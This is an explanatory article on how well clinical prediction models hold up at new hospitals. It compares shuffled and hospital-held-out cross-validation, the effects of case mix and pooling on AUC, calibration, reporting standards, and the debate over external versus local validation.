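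Shuffled cross-validation overestimated the macro-AUC with every algorithm, and the small spread of its scores across folds gave no sign of this. With XGBoost, holding out sources cut the total error of the estimate by about two-thirds. With the transformer, a type of neural network, the two methods had almost the same total error, because holding out sources gave estimates that were too low and varied more.

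The average error of the held-out estimate is close to zero partly because of the experiment's design. Each source serves as the new source in one round and as a held-out fold in the others, so the estimates and the true values cover the same five sources overall. The main remaining difference is that the models used for the estimates were trained on three sources instead of four.

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.90 in four sources and 0.70 in the fifth, regardless of which sources it trained on. When researchers set aside the difficult source, the held-out estimate is 0.90 and the true value is 0.70, an error of +0.20. When they set aside any other source, the estimate is 0.85 and the true value is 0.90, an error of −0.05. The five errors average zero, even though one is large. A team with four hospitals gets only one such estimate, so the total error is a better guide than the average to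 how far off that estimate might be. The residual network's total error was 0.137.

Leinonen and colleagues also ran shuffled cross-validation within a single source and tested the model on the other four. The cross-validation estimate was too optimistic in 19 of 20 combinations of source and algorithm, by up to 0.134. But for models trained on the American source, the average error was between −0.008 and +0.040, so an estimate from a single source can sometimes be nearly right.

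Differences in labelling probably explain some of the optimism. The Shandong hospital used a different coding system, and the researchers had to estimate which of its abnormal ECGs had a normal rhythm. Some sources also lack certain diagnoses, so the average AUC in a new source can cover a different set of diagnoses from the cross-validated average. More than 70% of the ECGs came from China, and the researchers didn't tune the neural networks.

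### When little is lost

The performance of the lung cancer model from Dhaka fell very little. The model uses 12 clinical predictors to predict recorded death in 1,782 patients. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* reports an AUC of 0.769 on the training data and 0.753 on the pooled predictions for the four held-out hospitals. The AUCs in individual hospitals ranged from 0.722 to 0.777.

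The score of 0.769 was measured on the training data, so the fall of 0.016 reflects overfitting as well as any effect of new hospitals. The overfitting should be small, because the model has 18 coefficients and the data include 770 deaths. Shuffled cross-validation would probably have given a score between 0.753 and 0.769, so the loss from moving to a new hospital may be close to zero.

These hospitals also differed very little. The share of patients recorded as dead was between 42.7% and 43.6% at all four, which is surprising for a public cancer institute and three private hospitals. Even if the true rates were identical, chance alone would produce larger differences about 99% of the time. The researchers used a public dataset with no missing values and couldn't determine how its creators had cleaned it. The result shows that a model can keep its AUC when hospitals are alike, but it is weak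 evidence that models usually do.

The main predictor was cancer stage, and mortality rose from 16% in stage I to 79% in stage IV. Such a strong relationship probably holds in most hospitals, which may also have helped.

### Pooled predictions can exaggerate the fall

When hospitals are held out, the pooled AUC can make a model look much worse than the average of its within-hospital AUCs.

Pooling predictions across hospitals can lower the AUC because each hospital's predictions come from a different model. When a hospital with a high event rate is held out, the remaining hospitals have a lower event rate, so the model tends to predict lower risks for the held-out hospital. The opposite tends to happen when a hospital with a low event rate is held out. The pooled AUC compares patients across hospitals, so these differences count as ranking mistakes.

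*Synchronous Differentiated Thyroid Carcinoma in Non-Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm* (2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers tried to predict which of 1,185 patients with a low-risk thyroid tumour also had thyroid cancer. Only 61 did, and eight of the 22 centres, which together had half the patients, recorded no such cancers. In shuffled cross-validation, a random forest had an AUC of 0.56. With centres held out, the pooled AUC was 0.31, much worse than guessing (0.5), but the average AUC within centres was 0.48.

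The same pattern appears in other studies, and it is weakest where event rates are most alike:

| Study | Event rate across centres | Average of centre AUCs | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid cancer, 22 centres | 0% to 32% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Haemodialysis, 4 centres | Not reported | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Sepsis and kidney injury, 5 centres | 29% to 43% | 0.900 | 0.883 |
| Lung cancer in Dhaka, 4 hospitals | 43% to 44% | 0.755 | 0.753 |

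The thyroid range covers centres with at least 15 patients, and the thyroid average covers the eight centres with enough cases. The second row, the haemodialysis model, comes from *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy*. This model estimates whether a patient's actual medication differs from the prescription. Its AUC was 0.701 after a bootstrap correction for optimism and 0.601 in the pooled held-out predictions. Averaging the four centres' AUCs instead gives 0.66, which would reduce the fall from 0.10 to 0.04. The third row is the Beijing study by Guo and colleagues.

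Pooling tends to inflate the AUC in shuffled cross-validation and deflate it when whole hospitals are held out, so the difference between the two pooled AUCs tends to overstate the fall in performance.

A fairer comparison uses the AUC within each hospital under both designs, on the same patients. In the thyroid study, the within-centre AUC was 0.48 both in shuffled cross-validation and with centres held out. The model ranked patients within a centre no better than chance under either design, so it had no within-centre performance to lose in new centres. Its overall AUC of 0.56 in shuffled cross-validation came from differences between centres.

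### The comparisons side by side

The table gives the fall in AUC unless it states otherwise.

| Study | Held out | Compared with | Fall | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, respiratory infection | 7 hospitals | One random split | 0.086 | No repeated splits for AUC |
| Zhang and colleagues, colorectal cancer | 15 studies | Average of 30 random splits | 0.030 | Studies, not hospitals; two had only one class |
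| Zhang and colleagues, colorectal cancer | 10 countries | Average of 30 random splits | 0.036 | One country had three samples |
| Leinonen and colleagues, ECGs | 5 sources | Shuffled cross-validation | 0.040 to 0.112 | Different labelling systems |
| Thyroid cancer | 22 centres | Shuffled cross-validation | 0.08 (averaged) | 61 cases; uneven recording |
| Haemodialysis | 4 centres | Bootstrap-corrected score | 0.04 (averaged) or 0.10 (pooled) | 328 patients |
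| Lung cancer in Dhaka | 4 hospitals | Training score | 0.016 | Hospitals unusually alike |
| Islam and colleagues, vital signs | 10 hospitals | Later hours of the same stays | Error up 8% to 13% | Patients also new |

Howard and colleagues measured an average fall of 0.069 for tumour slides, which lies within the same range. These figures don't support a single correction for a team to subtract from its shuffled AUC, because the studies differ in their comparison scores and researchers may be more likely to publish a comparison when the fall is large.

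### Earlier warnings and what followed

The best-known example in psychiatry is *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrelak and colleagues, 2024), which used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia to predict how patients would respond. Models did well on patients from the trial used to build them, but no better than chance on patients from other trials. Training on several trials together didn't improve predictions for a trial left out of the training data.

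Later work suggests that not every psychiatric model fails this way. Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, built a model that estimates the severity of a patient's depression from only five predictors. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.60 with actual severity in nine outside samples, and the lowest was 0.48. Estimating current severity is probably easier than predicting the response to a drug, so the two results don't conflict.

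*Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, in which competitors trained sepsis models on intensive-care records from two hospital systems. The organisers scored the models on hidden patients from those two systems and from a third that competitors had never seen. The best possible score was 1, and a model that never raised an alarm would score 0. The winning entry scored about 0.43 in each familiar system and −0.12 in the new one, which is worse than never raising an alarm.

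That score depends on an alarm threshold, so it can fall sharply even if a model still ranks patients fairly well. Moor, Bennett and colleagues later measured AUCs in intensive-care databases from several countries (*Predicting sepsis using deep learning across international sites*, 2023). The average AUC was 0.846 within the training sites and 0.761 at other sites. Further training on a small sample of local patients raised the average at other sites to 0.807.

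The developer of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product, had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first version. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) measured an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. This wasn't a paired comparison, because the two evaluations could differ in their definition of sepsis and the timing of predictions as well as in their patients.

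The second version did better in four health systems, but each had first tuned it on its own patients, so those results don't show how well an untuned model would perform in a new hospital.

### Case mix can lower the AUC of a correct model

Because similar patients are harder to rank, a model's AUC can fall in a new hospital even if every predicted risk there is right.

Suppose a model sorts patients into two groups with true risks of 10% and 40%, and these risks are correct in both of the following hospitals:

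| | General hospital | Referral hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 10% risk | 500 | 100 |
| Patients at 40% risk | 500 | 900 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Calibration is perfect in both hospitals. The AUC is 0.14 lower in the referral hospital because most pairs of patients there have the same risk, so the model gives both patients the same prediction.

For continuous risks, a simple formula shows how strong this effect is. If the outcome is uncommon, the model is correct, and the log odds of patients' risks follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then

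AUC ≈ Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula holds because patients with the outcome then have log odds that are s² higher on average than those of other patients, with the same spread. If s is 1.5, the AUC is about 0.86. If s is 1.0, it is about 0.76. A hospital with a narrower range of patients could therefore produce a fall as large as any in the table above without any fault in the model.

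Case mix may explain why the AUC at the children's hospital in Sichuan was only 0.654, the second-lowest of the seven. Age was one of the two most useful predictors in that study, and it varies much less among children than among patients in a general hospital. Hu and colleagues didn't separate the effect of case mix from other causes, so this explanation is untested.

An analyst can estimate the effect of case mix by calculating the AUC the model would have in the new hospital if its predicted risks there were correct. For each ordered pair of patients i and j, the chance that i has the outcome and j doesn't is p_i(1 − p_j), where p is the predicted risk. The expected AUC is the sum of these chances over pairs in which i has the higher predicted risk, divided by their sum over all pairs, with ties counting half in the first sum. Suppose the AUC is 0.85 in the old hospitals, the expected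 AUC in the new one is 0.79, and the observed AUC there is 0.76. Case mix then accounts for about 0.06 of the fall, and other causes account for the remaining 0.03. If the predicted risks are too extreme, the expected AUC will be too high and the calculation will understate the effect of case mix.

The remedy for a lower AUC depends on its cause. If the predicted risks are correct but the hospital's patients are similar to one another, retraining with the same predictors won't help much, and the hospital needs better predictors. If the relationship between predictors and outcome has changed, retraining on local patients may recover some of the lost performance. In both cases the model is worse at ranking the hospital's own patients by risk, so the lower AUC is not just a statistical artefact.

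### Fewer training patients and noisy small hospitals

Holding out a large hospital also leaves less data for training. In the colorectal cancer benchmark, Japan supplied 547 of the 1,953 samples, or 28%. Japan also had the lowest AUC of the ten countries with gradient boosting, 0.697. With 547 samples, the standard error is only about 0.02, so chance doesn't explain the low score. The Japanese samples may be unusual, the smaller training set may have produced a worse model, or both may be true.

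The team could test this by training another model on an equally small set that includes some Japanese samples, and scoring both models on the same remaining Japanese samples. The difference in scores would show how much it helps to include Japanese samples in training.

Scores from small units are noisy, and the lowest of many noisy scores will usually look bad even if the model works equally well everywhere. For example, the lowest AUC for gradient boosting among the held-out studies was 0.693, but that study had only 30 samples. The standard error of that AUC is about 0.08, so the true value could easily be close to the average of 0.827.

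Noise can also make a fall look smaller than it is. Canada had one person with cancer and two healthy people, and the model ranked them perfectly. Without Canada, the average for held-out countries drops from 0.821 to 0.801, so the fall from the 30-split average of 0.857 grows from 0.036 to 0.056.

### Calibration after the move

Only some of the studies measured calibration in new hospitals, and these often found larger problems than the AUC suggested. In the haemodialysis study, the calibration slope was 0.867 after the bootstrap correction and 0.362 in the pooled held-out predictions. Combined with the published intercept of 0.722, the slope of 0.362 means that patients with a predicted chance of 50% had a true chance of about 67%, and those at 95% had one of about 86%, so the model greatly exaggerated the differences between patients. As with AUC, some of this miscalibration may come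 from pooling predictions from four different models.

The thyroid researchers calculated a prediction interval of 0.24 to 7.84 for the ratio of observed to expected cases in a new centre, which could therefore plausibly record about a quarter as many cases as predicted or nearly eight times as many. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in how carefully pathologists looked for and recorded very small cancers, but it would make the predicted risks useless whatever its cause.

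Zhang and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better. In the data, 46% of people had cancer, and predicting 46% for everyone would give a score of 0.248. Gradient boosting scored 0.145 on the random split and 0.180 on average in held-out countries. Recalibrating the predictions with data from the training countries reduced the held-out average to 0.169. Recalibration made the predictions worse for some combinations of model and country, because the right correction for one country can be wrong for another.

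The Dhaka model kept both its AUC and its calibration, with a calibration slope of 0.911 and an intercept close to zero. This is unsurprising because mortality was the same in all four hospitals. Hu and colleagues measured calibration only on the random split, where the average slope was already 0.41. They gave extra weight to the rarer outcomes during training, which tends to distort predicted risks, so the predictions would have needed recalibration even in hospitals the model had seen.

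### What separates large falls from small ones

The studies differ most clearly in how much the outcome varied between hospitals. In the Dhaka study, mortality was nearly identical across hospitals and the AUC barely fell. The ECG sources used different coding systems, the thyroid centres recorded cancers very unevenly, and the Sichuan hospitals' co-infection rates ranged from 4.5% to 40.5%. The AUC fell by more in these three studies, but they also differ from the Dhaka study in their predictors, algorithms and sample sizes, so the comparison can't establish that variation in the outcome caused the larger falls.

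A shared protocol doesn't guarantee a small fall in performance, because it can standardise measurement without making the patients alike. The Sichuan hospitals used the same surveillance rules, but one treated only children, and the median age at the others was as high as 35.

Evidence is mixed on whether using fewer predictors reduces the fall in performance. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with 378 measures of what the gut bacteria can do, instead of 2,543 measures of which bacteria were present. With gradient boosting, holding out studies lowered the AUC from the single random split by 0.012 for the smaller set and 0.047 for the larger. With a penalised regression, the falls were 0.045 and 0.056. Chance differences between splits could explain much of the difference in these falls, and the smaller set had a lower AUC under every design. Using few predictors does not by itself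 prevent a fall, since the haemodialysis model had only three.

Flexible algorithms don't consistently lose more performance than simpler ones. In the ECG study, the residual network had the largest average fall in macro-AUC and the transformer the smallest, although both are large neural networks. When the researchers instead pooled the predictions for all diagnoses into one AUC, logistic regression had the largest fall, 0.180. In the colorectal cancer benchmark, gradient boosting lost less than penalised regression, and neural networks designed to handle differences between studies did no better than gradient boosting.

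*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) reports that intensive-care models of low and medium complexity kept their performance significantly better than complex ones when moved between a Dresden hospital and the American database MIMIC-IV. The simpler models also needed much less local data to predict well. When a hospital had enough data of its own, models trained there usually beat those trained elsewhere, so such a hospital may do better to train its own model than to look for one that transfers well.

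## Which claims does each kind of validation support?

A validation result applies to patients, hospitals and periods like those in the test data. The right test therefore depends on where and when a team plans to use the model. Collins and colleagues recommend a separate validation for each intended population or setting.

### Matching the test to the planned use

The table applies this to the invented sepsis model. The figures and the hospital called St Mary's are also invented.

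| Planned use | Suitable test | A claim it supports | A claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same six hospitals, under current conditions | Shuffled cross-validation | "We expect an AUC of about 0.90 in new patients at these six hospitals." | "The model will work at a seventh hospital." |
| New hospitals similar to the six | Hospital-held-out cross-validation | "At a similar new hospital, we expect an AUC between 0.72 and 0.92." | "The AUC at St Mary's will be 0.85." |
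| The same hospitals for years to come | Training on earlier patients and testing on later ones | "A model trained on patients from 2020 to 2023 was still well calibrated in 2025." | "The model will be well calibrated in 2030." |
| St Mary's, starting next month | A test on recent patients at St Mary's | "Over the past year, predicted and observed risks agreed at St Mary's." | "The model is validated." |

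Some plans need more than one of these tests. A team that wants to use the model at new hospitals for five years could train it on earlier patients from five hospitals and test it on later patients from a sixth.

Testing on later patients matters because calibration can worsen while the AUC stays the same, as it did with the heart surgery model EuroSCORE. Van Calster and colleagues add that using a model can change the outcomes it predicts. If a sepsis warning leads to effective early treatment, fewer high-risk patients will develop sepsis, and the model will seem to overestimate risk.

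Temporal validation tests very little when the two periods are close together. *Development and temporal validation of a nomogram for predicting ICU 28-day mortality* (2025) built a model on eICU patients from 2014 and tested it on patients from 2015 to assess its "stability and generalizability under evolving healthcare environments". Both years come from the same database of 208 hospitals, so a good result shows only that performance held up for about a year in those hospitals.

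Collins and colleagues advise against setting aside the latest patients when building a model, because the final model then misses the most recent data. A team can avoid this by treating the latest year like a fold, testing a temporary model on it and then training the final model on all years. Collins and colleagues also mention temporal recalibration, which estimates the predictors' weights from all years and the baseline risk from only the most recent ones.

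None of these tests shows that patients benefit when doctors use the model. Showing that requires a study of patient outcomes, such as a randomised trial.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Two checklists cover the reporting of multi-hospital prediction studies. TRIPOD-Cluster, which Debray and colleagues explain item by item, has 19 items for studies whose patients come in groups, such as hospitals. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) has 27 items for any clinical prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. These are the items that bear on differences between hospitals:

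| What to report | TRIPOD-Cluster | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of centres | 10a (number only) | 6a |
| Patients, events, dates and missing data in each hospital | 10b | 20b |
| How the analysis handled differences between hospitals in the model's parameters | 8c | 12d |
| How it handled and measured differences in performance | 8f | 12d |
| Performance in each hospital, with uncertainty intervals | 13a | No direct equivalent |
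| Results on how performance varied | 13b | 23b, "if examined" |
| Recalibration or other updating, and its results | 8g, 14 | 12f, 24 |
| Where the model is likely to apply | 17 | 27c |

Because item 23b applies only "if examined", a team that shuffles patients from six hospitals and never looks at the hospitals separately can satisfy TRIPOD+AI without reporting results for any individual hospital. TRIPOD-Cluster, by its own description, does apply to that team, because it covers any model developed or validated with clustered data. But TRIPOD+AI refers readers to TRIPOD-Cluster as a checklist for studies that account for clustering or explore differences in performance, so a team that ignored the hospitals could conclude that it doesn't apply.

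Debray and colleagues also want the abstract to report how performance varied. The abstract of the Dutch study of pregnancies with slow fetal growth left out how calibration varied across the six hospitals, so it would not have met this recommendation.

Both checklists cover only what researchers report, so a badly designed study can comply in full. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging a study's quality, 16 about model development and 18 about model evaluation. They fall into four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis.

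PROBAST+AI defines risk of bias as the potential for systematic error in estimates of a model's performance for the target population. By this definition, the same shuffled AUC of 0.90 can be nearly unbiased for the six training hospitals and too high for new ones, so a reviewer has to decide on the target population before judging the analysis. Reviewers also use the tool to assess applicability, or whether a study fits their intended use, including the population and setting.

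Nobody seems to have published an audit of how often multi-hospital studies follow the items on differences between hospitals. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system that would make such audits easier to compare. The closest evidence is a review by Wynants and colleagues, which is older than all three documents. They found that most multicentre studies ignored differences between centres.

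### Does one external hospital settle the matter?

In many papers, researchers treat one good result at an outside hospital as proof that a model generalizes. *Machine Learning–Augmented Traditional Analysis of Lactate vs Lactate-to-Albumin Ratio for Predicting Mortality* (2026) describes models that predict death in patients with sepsis. The researchers trained the models on eICU data and tested them on 3,300 patients in MIMIC-IV. The best AUC for death in hospital within 28 days was 0.723, about the same as in internal validation. The researchers concluded that this confirmed "robust generalizability across independent multicenter datasets". But the MIMIC-IV patients all came from one medical centre in Boston, so the result shows only that the models ranked patients about as well there as in the training data.

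de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, show how much can depend on the choice of test data. They used records of 11,931 patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, from 14 trials and registries on four continents. The model uses six predictors, including age, clinical condition on admission and the size of the aneurysm, to predict death or severe disability at three months or later.

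The model's AUC was 0.77 after a bootstrap correction for optimism. The researchers then left out each of the 14 studies in turn and treated each result as if it were the only external validation. Seven of the results were:

| Study left out | Patients | AUC (95% interval) | AUC expected from case mix | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMASH, a trial of magnesium | 327 | 0.52 (0.45–0.59) | 0.78 | 0.42 |
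| Leeds registry | 117 | 0.66 (0.52–0.79) | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| ISAT, a trial of aneurysm repair | 2,143 | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| IHAST, a trial of cooling during surgery | 1,000 | 0.71 (0.66–0.76) | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| HHU, a small German trial | 60 | 0.75 (0.59–0.91) | 0.71 | −1.40 |
| Utrecht registry | 433 | 0.76 (0.68–0.83) | 0.78 | −1.03 |
| SHOP, a New York registry | 1,500 | 0.84 (0.82–0.86) | 0.80 | 0.47 |

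A team with only the IMASH data would have concluded that the model was useless. With only the SHOP data, the team would have concluded that the model ranked patients better than its developers had found. In the Utrecht data, the model ranked patients well but predicted risks that were far too high. In ISAT, the average predicted risk was right, but the model ranked patients less well.

The average AUC over all 14 studies was 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.78. De Winkel and colleagues didn't calculate a prediction interval, but one can be calculated from their published AUCs. The between-study standard deviation τ is about 0.37 on the logit scale, which gives a 95% prediction interval of 0.55 to 0.87 for a new study. The AUCs come from whole studies carried out over 30 years, so AUCs from hospitals in a single network would probably differ less.

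The reasons for a low AUC also varied. IHAST enrolled only patients in good condition, and the AUC expected from that case mix was 0.68. In IMASH, the expected AUC was 0.78 and the observed one was 0.52, so case mix can't explain the result, although de Winkel and colleagues say it does. The calibration slope in IMASH was 0.10, so the predictors had almost no relationship with the outcome there. This is odd for a model that includes age and clinical condition, and might reflect a problem with how the trial's data were coded. A team with no other dataset couldn't tell a coding problem from a bad model.

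Van Calster and colleagues criticise a common rule that calls a model validated if the confidence interval for the new AUC includes the original AUC. Small samples make a model more likely to pass, because they give wider intervals. The subarachnoid model, whose original AUC was 0.77, would pass in Leeds, where the interval is so wide that it also includes 0.52, but would fail in SHOP, where it ranked patients better than expected.

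### The dispute over external and local validation

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever finally validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. More careful measurement can even make a model's predictions worse. For example, if a model was fitted to hurried blood pressure readings, its weights may be wrong for a hospital that measures carefully.

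Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting death from covid-19 that researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The prediction interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital could see anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to almost twice as many. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that researchers should build fewer new models and test promising ones in many more places. They also want each hospital to validate a model locally before using it and to monitor it afterwards. Good results in tens of varied locations would be reassuring, they write, but would not guarantee good results in the next location.

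Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, go further and argue that external validation is the wrong test. In their view, it may not even be necessary for establishing that a model is reliable or useful. Their argument has several parts:

- Researchers usually pick external datasets because they are available, so the data rarely represent the hospitals that will use the model.
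- Many models use "operational inputs", which reflect how a hospital delivers care, such as when staff order tests. A model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai would be suspicious, because care in those places differs so much.
- Companies now adapt models to each customer, as Epic did with the second version of its sepsis model. An external test of one fixed model doesn't describe the adapted versions.

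Youssef and colleagues propose "recurring local validation" instead. Each hospital tests the model on its own past records, then runs it in "silent mode", recording its predictions without showing them to doctors. The hospital compares these predictions with what happened to the patients, adjusts the model if necessary, and repeats the checks for as long as it uses the model.

Both groups want a test at every hospital before doctors rely on a model, so they disagree mainly about whether results from other hospitals are still worth collecting. There are good reasons to collect them. A hospital has to choose a model before spending months testing it, and results from elsewhere help it avoid poor ones. Collins and colleagues also argue that a model is more likely to work in an untested setting if many external validations have gone well. Outside hospitals also exposed the problems with Epic's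 first sepsis model, one of Youssef and colleagues' own examples.

Validating a model on a single external dataset in the paper that introduces it adds little. Collins et al. and Van Calster et al. criticise journals that require this, because it encourages researchers to choose a convenient dataset or report only a favourable result. Collins et al. prefer that developers use all their data to build the model, check it by holding out each hospital in turn, and leave external validation to later studies.

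### What local validation costs a small hospital

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. A hospital with 2,000 eligible patients a year and an event rate of 2% would have 40 events a year, so it would need two and a half to five years to reach that number. By then, the model or the patients may have changed. Validation studies often have too few events. Debray and colleagues cite a review in which 79% of validation studies of covid-19 models had fewer than 100.

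*External validation and cross-center transportability of phenotypic age acceleration and laboratory frailty* (2026) shows how imprecise validation results can be when there are too few events. The researchers took a model of death within a year of surgery from a hospital in Shandong, China, and tested it at one in Jiangsu, where only 23 patients died. The AUC was 0.60 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.73). The calibration slope was 2.61 (0.09 to 5.13), so the predicted risks could have been far too extreme or not nearly extreme enough.

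Youssef and colleagues reply that even small amounts of local data can help adapt a model, and that a hospital without past records can collect data in silent mode. Both are true, but a few dozen events are too few to show whether the adaptation worked. Silent mode also needs staff who can connect the model to the record system and check which patients had the outcome.

A small hospital with 40 expected events in a year can estimate the ratio of observed to expected events to within about 30%. That is precise enough to detect a model that predicts half the true risk, but not one that is wrong by a fifth.

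A hospital can also combine its own data with results from other hospitals. In the Leeds registry, the local AUC was 0.66 with an interval of 0.52 to 0.79. If Leeds is one draw from the distribution of studies above, with an average AUC of 0.74 and a τ of 0.37, the combined estimate is about 0.70 with an interval of 0.59 to 0.79. That average includes Leeds, but this makes little difference. Including the other studies raises the lower limit from 0.52 to 0.59, which wasn't possible with the 117 Leeds patients alone. This is a practical argument for keeping external validation, and it is strongest for the hospitals that would find local validation hardest.

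### What recalibration and retraining recover

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment*, tested a model of death in hospital among intensive-care patients aged 65 or over. They had data from 12 centres in four countries and compared three ways to update the model:

- **Recalibration** keeps the model and adjusts its predicted risks. Platt scaling does this with an intercept and a slope, and isotonic regression with a flexible curve that never falls as predicted risk rises.
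- **Incremental training** continues training the existing model on local patients.
- **Retraining** fits the model afresh.

The AUC was between 0.804 and 0.864 in the US and Austrian centres, but lower in the two Asian ones:

| Centre | AUC of the original model | Gain from retraining | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.753 | 0.066 | 0.819 |
| China | 0.698 | 0.076 | 0.774 |

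Retraining brought performance at the South Korean centre into the range of the US and Austrian centres, but performance at the Chinese centre remained below that range. Some of the remaining difference could come from case mix, which retraining can't change. Incremental training improved performance in most centres, and recalibration improved calibration across the centres.

Recalibration does little to improve how well a model ranks patients by risk. *Perioperative nutrition-related laboratory profiles predict outcomes after digestive procedures* (2026) tested a model of death within a year on 8,456 admissions in MIMIC-IV. There were 79% more deaths than the model predicted. Recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.277 to 0.227, but the AUC of 0.676 hardly changed. Since 45% of the admissions were followed by death within a year, predicting a 45% risk for everyone would have given a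 Brier score of about 0.248, which is better than the original predictions and slightly worse than the recalibrated ones.

The ELDER-ICU results support both sides of the dispute. Local adaptation can recover much of the lost performance, as Youssef and colleagues argue, but a comparison across centres was needed to show that the original model was adequate in some places and needed retraining in others. A retrained model is a new model, so the original model's results elsewhere no longer apply to it, and the hospital has to test it on local patients whose data were not used in the retraining.

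### A reporting template

A team with data from several hospitals could report the following. The item numbers refer to TRIPOD-Cluster, which requires some of these details only in general terms.

| Report | Example of what to write | Item |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "For adult wards in general hospitals in this region." | 3a, 17 |
| Hospitals | Type, dates, patients and events for each one | 10b |
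| Folds | "Each fold was one hospital. We repeated all modelling steps, including predictor selection, in every round." | 8b |
| Baseline risk in a new hospital | "We used the average intercept of the training hospitals." | 8d |
| Results by hospital | AUC, calibration-in-the-large and calibration slope, each with a 95% interval | 13a |
| Variation between hospitals | τ and the 95% prediction interval for each measure | 8f, 13b |
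| Updating | What the team changed, using how many local patients, and the results on other local patients | 8g, 14 |
| Limits | Types of hospital, regions and periods that the data don't cover | 16c, 17 |

If the team has run only shuffled cross-validation, it should replace "low variance across folds shows that the model generalises" with "Low variance across shuffled folds shows that our average score depends little on how we split the patients; we have not tested the model at other hospitals." If it has also held out each hospital, it can add, "When we left out each hospital in turn, the AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.89, and we expect it to be between 0.72 and 0.92 at a similar new hospital."
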